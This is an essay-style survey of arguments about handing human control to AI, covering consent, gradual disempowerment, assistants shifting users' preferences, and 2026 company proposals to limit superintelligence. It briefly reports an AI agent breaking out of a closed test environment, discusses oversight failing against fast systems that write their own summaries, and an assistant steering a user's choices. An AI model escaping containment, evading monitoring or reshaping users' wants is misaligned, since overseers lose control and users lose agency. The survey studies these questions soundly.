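The night watchman would dominate people even though they would keep nearly all their votes and skills. President Claude might take more decisions away from them each day but dominate them less, as long as it could not ignore an election. A citizen who cares mainly about daily influence could reasonably choose the watchman, but one who fears a permanent mistake should choose the president.

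### Teslo on consent and democracy

Teslo objects that democracy would have no obvious meaning after handing control to an AI, and she can't see at what point most of humanity would consent to it. She describes an employee of a leading AI company who casually told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by an AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He sounded to her as though someone else had already settled the matter.

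A worldwide vote is the simplest way to seek consent to rule by an AI, but it would still leave many people ruled without their consent. If every adult could take part and 60% voted in favour, two adults in five would have a new ruler against their will, including most people in some countries, and none of them could emigrate to escape it. People born later would have had no vote.

A child born in Belgium is subject to Belgian law without having agreed to it, but she can grow up to vote, campaign and stand for office, or move to Portugal. Her power to change the arrangement later makes up for much of the missing consent at the start. A supporter of handover could argue that nobody agreed to existing governments either, but that argument works for President Claude at best, and not for God, because handover to an AI that nobody can remove would take away this later power.

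Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an essay that gives a stronger answer. It argues that humans should hand control to philosophically reflective AIs because they would be more likely to get important moral questions right and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. The essay responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously.

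The argument for handing control to a benevolent AI has considerable force if the likely alternative is rule by a few companies or generals. Most people would lose their say either way, and they might prefer the AI because it would be impartial. But this comparison shows at most that handover is the lesser evil. Even an AI that knew what was best for people would need their consent, just as a surgeon who is certain that an operation is best for a conscious patient still has to ask her. Supporters would also need a way to tell an AI with better moral judgement than their own from a persuasive AI with bad judgement, and the two might look much the same.

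Another defence of handover appeals to necessity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea, but writes that every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, the decision that most needs public consent is whether to build it, because by the time a company could truthfully tell voters that handover was their only safe choice, it would already have made that decision for them. Sparrow reaches the same point from the theory of freedom, and thinks anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider the research.

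### Zhou on the small surrenders

Other people react to handover with something closer to disgust. The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) opens *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* with a talk he had looked forward to, in which Claude had obviously written all the speaker's slides. He says he felt the same way when he read Alexander's prompt to a godlike AI, and when Elon Musk wrote that humanity could do well as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

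He had it again when a friend used Claude to improve a record for finishing the video game *Pokémon Blue* as fast as possible with software assistance. The friend had never played the game for speed, but after a couple of days of prompting he held the world record.

Nobody has lost any rights in these cases. The speaker was free to write his own slides, and the friend was exercising proxy agency in Bandura's sense. A defender of AI could say that Zhou is mourning a kind of effort that he personally admires and is still free to make. This is a fair answer about slides and video games, because someone who wants to give a talk in his own words can do so whatever the other speakers do.

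Opting out is a poor answer to the handover of power to AI, because one person can't opt out of a government. Zhou could refuse every AI product on sale and still live under the arrangements of an all-powerful AI. His examples do suggest how people might come to accept this, though, because if they no longer mind whether a speaker wrote the talk, they may also be slower to ask who wrote the law.

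## How many small delegations add up, and proposals to keep people in control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose as much influence through many small delegations as through a deliberate handover, even if no AI tries to seize power. A bank might replace its loan officers, a newspaper its reporters and a police force its analysts, each because AI is cheaper or better. None of them means to change who runs the country, but Kulveit and colleagues think that enough such replacements could leave people unable to command resources or affect what happens, and that the loss could be permanent.

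### Being needed as a source of influence

People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because these institutions need them. A café that treats its staff and customers badly will lose both, even if nobody organises a protest. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

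In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have most of the money, which they have mainly because companies pay for their labour.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Workers now earn 100 units, so they are two-thirds richer. This would look like a boom, and it might improve people's welfare. But workers' spending now directs only 10% of production, down from 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

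They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. If AI companies bid against households for land and energy and prices triple, the workers in the example could buy only a little more than half as much land and energy as before.

Wages may give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI begins to take over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that waited for wages to fall would therefore start responding very late.

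Employers face several pressures to use AI in place of people. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than its competitors. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such costs for AI. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and the resulting shortage of workers will give employers another reason to use AI.

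### States and cultures that need fewer people

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly why states built schools and extended the right to vote, since rulers wanted skilled workers and a motivated army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

Dean Ball, who once predicted that AI agents would obey managers in unison and now heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, makes much the same argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He writes that a state may no longer need to bargain with its people if it can draw its revenue from data centres and keep order with machines. People could then be losing their power even while they still elect representatives.

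Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil money. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can more easily ignore everyone else. Norway is an exception, with a huge oil income and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. This suggests that good institutions can survive for decades when a state needs its citizens somewhat less, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

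The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues see ideas and customs as competing to spread. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who adopt it, while a very destructive creed tends to die out with its followers. If AI systems write and recommend most of what circulates, and eventually make up much of the audience, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community.

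Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and this one case is weak evidence for a forecast about civilisation.

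Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, though the peoples themselves have little influence over the states around them. People in that position would have much more than idle leisure, but they would have no say in most of what affected them.

### How losses spread

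Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which governments might restrain companies, and voters might restrain governments, can also carry influence in the other direction. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

Suppose AI has taken most of the jobs in a country, and voters demand a basic income, which the government funds by taxing AI companies. Nobody goes hungry, but the people now depend on the government, which depends on a handful of companies for its revenue. If ministers later decide to postpone an election, people without jobs can't threaten to strike or stop paying taxes. Using the state to repair the economy has made control of the state more important at a time when people are losing that control.

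This can happen without anyone intending harm. Employers respond to their competitors, voters ask for something sensible, and ministers provide it. Delegation also gets harder to reverse over time, because a country that has trained no loan officers or police analysts for 20 years can't suddenly replace its AI systems with people. Stopping an aerosol programme that masks a lot of warming poses a similar but more severe problem.

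### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

AI could also make people more powerful by giving everyone an excellent lawyer, economist and lobbyist. If these advisers did what their users wanted, and the users wanted to keep their influence, it is not obvious why they would lose it. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates, which would argue for people's interests, among their proposed remedies.

Advice that is good for each person can be bad for the group when everyone follows it. Suppose a town has ten bakeries with five employees each. An honest adviser tells every owner that robots would save her £100,000 a year, and that she will go out of business if she keeps her staff while the others replace theirs. All ten owners follow this advice. Fifty people lose their jobs, and the bakeries' sales fall because some of those people were their best customers.

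The same advisers could warn the owners of this outcome and, in an afternoon, negotiate an agreement to prevent it. That would be much faster than ordinary politics, which can take years to get a few thousand people to agree. But someone would have to enforce the agreement, and a bakery in the next town could ignore it and sell cheaper bread. Advisers can also bargain only with what their clients have, such as votes, property or work that somebody wants, so they would help most if people used them early.

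People could own the AI companies instead of working for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership may not protect anyone during very rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares in AI companies would still give people votes as well as income, which seems better than a payment that a minister can stop.

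Another objection is that societies already look after people whose work they don't need. Most rich democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensioners. This is encouraging, but pensioners vote, many have working children, and nearly everyone hopes to become one. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slaveholders needed their slaves. So Kulveit and colleagues probably overstate how much good government depends on people being needed. People whose work was no longer needed would still have their votes and other people's goodwill, and their treatment would depend heavily on how long those lasted.

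*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a strict law could interrupt that progress. So far, though, AI has improved faster than most people expected, and companies have hardly begun to use what today's systems can do.

Ball thinks many in the industry have overestimated how quickly AI will push people aside. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that if he had described today's AI to one of them five or ten years ago, that person would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of past forecasts. But in Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages also hold up until late, so both sides should expect a healthy job market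 now.

That makes the theory hard to test with ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. If these rose for years while people's votes and purchases still changed outcomes as much as before, the theory would look weaker.

### When an adviser changes what people want

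In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that it isn't enough for AI to do what people intend, because AI can change what they intend. They think people have few biological or psychological defences against losing agency this way.

Suppose a woman slightly prefers television to her choir and would choose it on 52% of her free evenings. Her AI assistant always suggests whatever she is most likely to want, so it suggests television every time, and she agrees. If each evening of television closes a tenth of the gap between her current preference and 100%, she would choose television 83% of the time after ten evenings and 94% after twenty. She stops going to choir, even though the assistant followed her wishes every night.

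Mitelut and his co-authors found that a loss of agency could arise even in very simple simulated environments, where a program learned from rewards which actions to recommend. They want developers to treat people's long-term agency as a separate goal. A system would estimate how a suggestion might affect the person's ability to choose later before making it.

It is hard to say which changes in what people want count as a loss. Friends, teachers and novels cause such changes too, and a man who takes up singing because his neighbour persuaded him has probably gained something. Mitelut and his co-authors think AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgements because people won't be able to. But then people would be delegating a choice of aims to protect their ability to choose aims. A simpler precaution would be for the assistant to occasionally mention options like the choir.

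### Five requirements for controlling a superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a more sweeping argument in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says meaningful human control of an AI system requires that people can understand what it is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do essentially none of this reliably with a superintelligence.

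One of his reasons is that control can turn into a contest, which people would lose to an opponent that thinks faster and plans better. Another is that competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more and neglect safeguards. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to meaningfully control.

Speed alone is a serious problem. If a system runs at 50 times human speed and its supervisor goes home for 16 hours, it will do 800 hours of thinking, or 20 working weeks, before she comes back. She could read a summary, but the system would have written it, and it would be out of date by the time she finished.

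Aguirre's requirements for control are stricter than those of Chin and colleagues, under whose account a city can control its water supply without directly controlling the AI system that runs it. His argument is strongest for a system that acts freely in the world and weaker for one that only proposes proofs or molecules, because people can check these by other means and can decline to use them. Aguirre has also argued for building powerful but more limited AI tools instead of superintelligence.

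Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, hopes AI can do much of the supervising. As Mowshowitz describes his view, people would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep the trustworthy ones ahead of any that went wrong. Barak doesn't think this will work at the current pace of progress. He thinks it would require a cap on that pace, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

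### Did Anthropic want a handover?

In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly about how much control people should give up. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should let superintelligent systems make some of its decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

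Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and order humans around. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he sketched a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people.

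Amodei answered within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He accused Axios, which had published the report, of confusing AI that governs people with AI that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

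His distinction covers most of those remarks. A self-driving car carries out a delegated operation, and an AI system that leads a research group is mostly searching for answers. The economy fits less easily, because a system that decides what to reward in people is choosing aims, even if it draws on human values. But Amodei offered such an economy as one possibility among several. He has also said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even though they decide less well than AI would.

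Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He calls the idea mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and has considerable influence in AI safety and at Anthropic. Mowshowitz also opposes handover but disagrees with Williams about Amodei. He finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and the closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

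It seems fair to accept the denial, but Amodei's private opinion matters less than this argument suggests. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a company whose leaders sincerely oppose handover could still help bring about much the same result by selling very good products to banks and ministries. This would also apply to OpenAI and Meta. Amodei made a related complaint when he accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without substantially changing what they build.

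### Three proposals

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The same day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. Ball had already written about what he calls the silent consensus and listed principles for his team's work at OpenAI. The three proposals differ mainly in how specific they are and who would enforce them.

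| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | Cap how far AI may exceed people, and require proof of safeguards before each step up | AI companies would agree on shared rules, with no named inspector | Where the first limit lies, and what happens to a company that breaks it |
| Ball's principles | Keep human institutions in charge, and tie serious actions by AI to a responsible person or organisation | Laws and new institutions, still to be designed | How to balance the principles when they conflict |
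| Amodei's law | Test models, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI | Government agencies with the power to block a model | How much risk is too much, and which decisions people should keep |

### OpenAI's limits

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. Their reason, which is close to one of Aguirre's, is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The shared limits OpenAI calls for could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

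Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Companies can calculate perplexity cheaply and compare it between models, as long as they use the same text and count words the same way.

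Perplexity is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, which were not superintelligent. A company could also make a model much more capable by giving it better tools or more time to think, without changing its perplexity. Perplexity might still help to enforce a limit chosen on other grounds. OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

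OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. When an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result. This suggests that a company can pause when it is alarmed enough, but it also shows why companies would be reluctant to do so often.

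Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That would be true if companies could loosen the limits whenever they were ready to build something bigger. Loosening them would be especially easy if a person working with AI counted as a more capable person, because each new model would then raise the limit for the next one. The proposal could be very strict if an independent body had the power to refuse such changes.

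### Ball's principles

Ball says the AI industry has quietly come to believe that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He calls this a consensus because people in the industry think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good. The AI company employee who told Teslo he saw no other option is an example. Ball says he despises this consensus and that people can use AI to extend their own abilities instead.

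Ball's principles favour individual autonomy, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth. He wants power balanced so that no small group can dominate the rest, but not spread as widely as possible, since that could let any malicious person harm thousands of others. He also wants any AI action that could seriously harm bystanders or their property to be traceable to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation. This is similar to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, except that Ball doesn't require the responsible party to understand the system.

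Ball raises the difficulty himself. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that nothing else protects, and says they will not be enough. If people have had power mainly because rulers needed them, a principle that human institutions should come first doesn't replace that power. Ball's team has only begun its work, and he accepts that he may be wrong. He said in his lecture that much of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete human ones.

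One of his colleagues at OpenAI, who writes under the name roon, is less hopeful. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon says that willingness to work with increasingly capable machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they set out to do.

### Amodei's law

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. His November essay is the most concrete of the three proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, disclose serious incidents and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release or training if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

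He also proposes a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily, and it has delayed training its next model by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these steps would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2040*. His estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

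| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland supports most of the proposed law but thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

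In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons not to let Amodei set the pace, but weaker objections to the law he now proposes, which would let government agencies overrule him. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits.

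### Mowshowitz's charge that nobody has a plan

Mowshowitz sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He writes that most of their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but that they have nothing better to offer. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work out the details later. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that good choices can make the risks very small. He also thinks that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, encourages other companies to race.

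The companies could reply that nobody can write a complete plan for living with systems that don't exist yet, and that testing, monitoring and slower progress are sensible under almost any plan. OpenAI also says it wants to spread power widely rather than concentrate it in a few companies, governments or individuals. These are reasonable answers for the next year or two, but Mowshowitz is right that none of the three proposals explains how people would stay in charge of something much smarter than they are. If nobody ever agreed to raise OpenAI's limits, they would amount to not building superintelligence, which is the one alternative he accepts.

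### Limits on everyday delegation

Even a strict cap on superintelligence would leave banks, newspapers and police forces free to replace people with the AI that already exists. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measures aimed at everyday uses of AI. Governments could require that certain critical decisions be made by people, restrict how much property AI systems can own, and tax the income from AI to subsidise human work.

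Such rules cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies will try to avoid them. Strict rules also put a country at a disadvantage. If two economies start equal, and one grows by 3% a year under strict rules while the other grows by 5% without them, the second will be 47% larger after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

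Some of their other suggestions would have much smaller drawbacks. They want democratic processes to be faster and more representative, and AI systems to produce work that people can understand. For example, a parliament could let AI draft its laws but refuse to vote on any bill that its members could not explain to their constituents in their own words. Members would have to spend more time reading, but this would hardly make the country fall behind its rivals.
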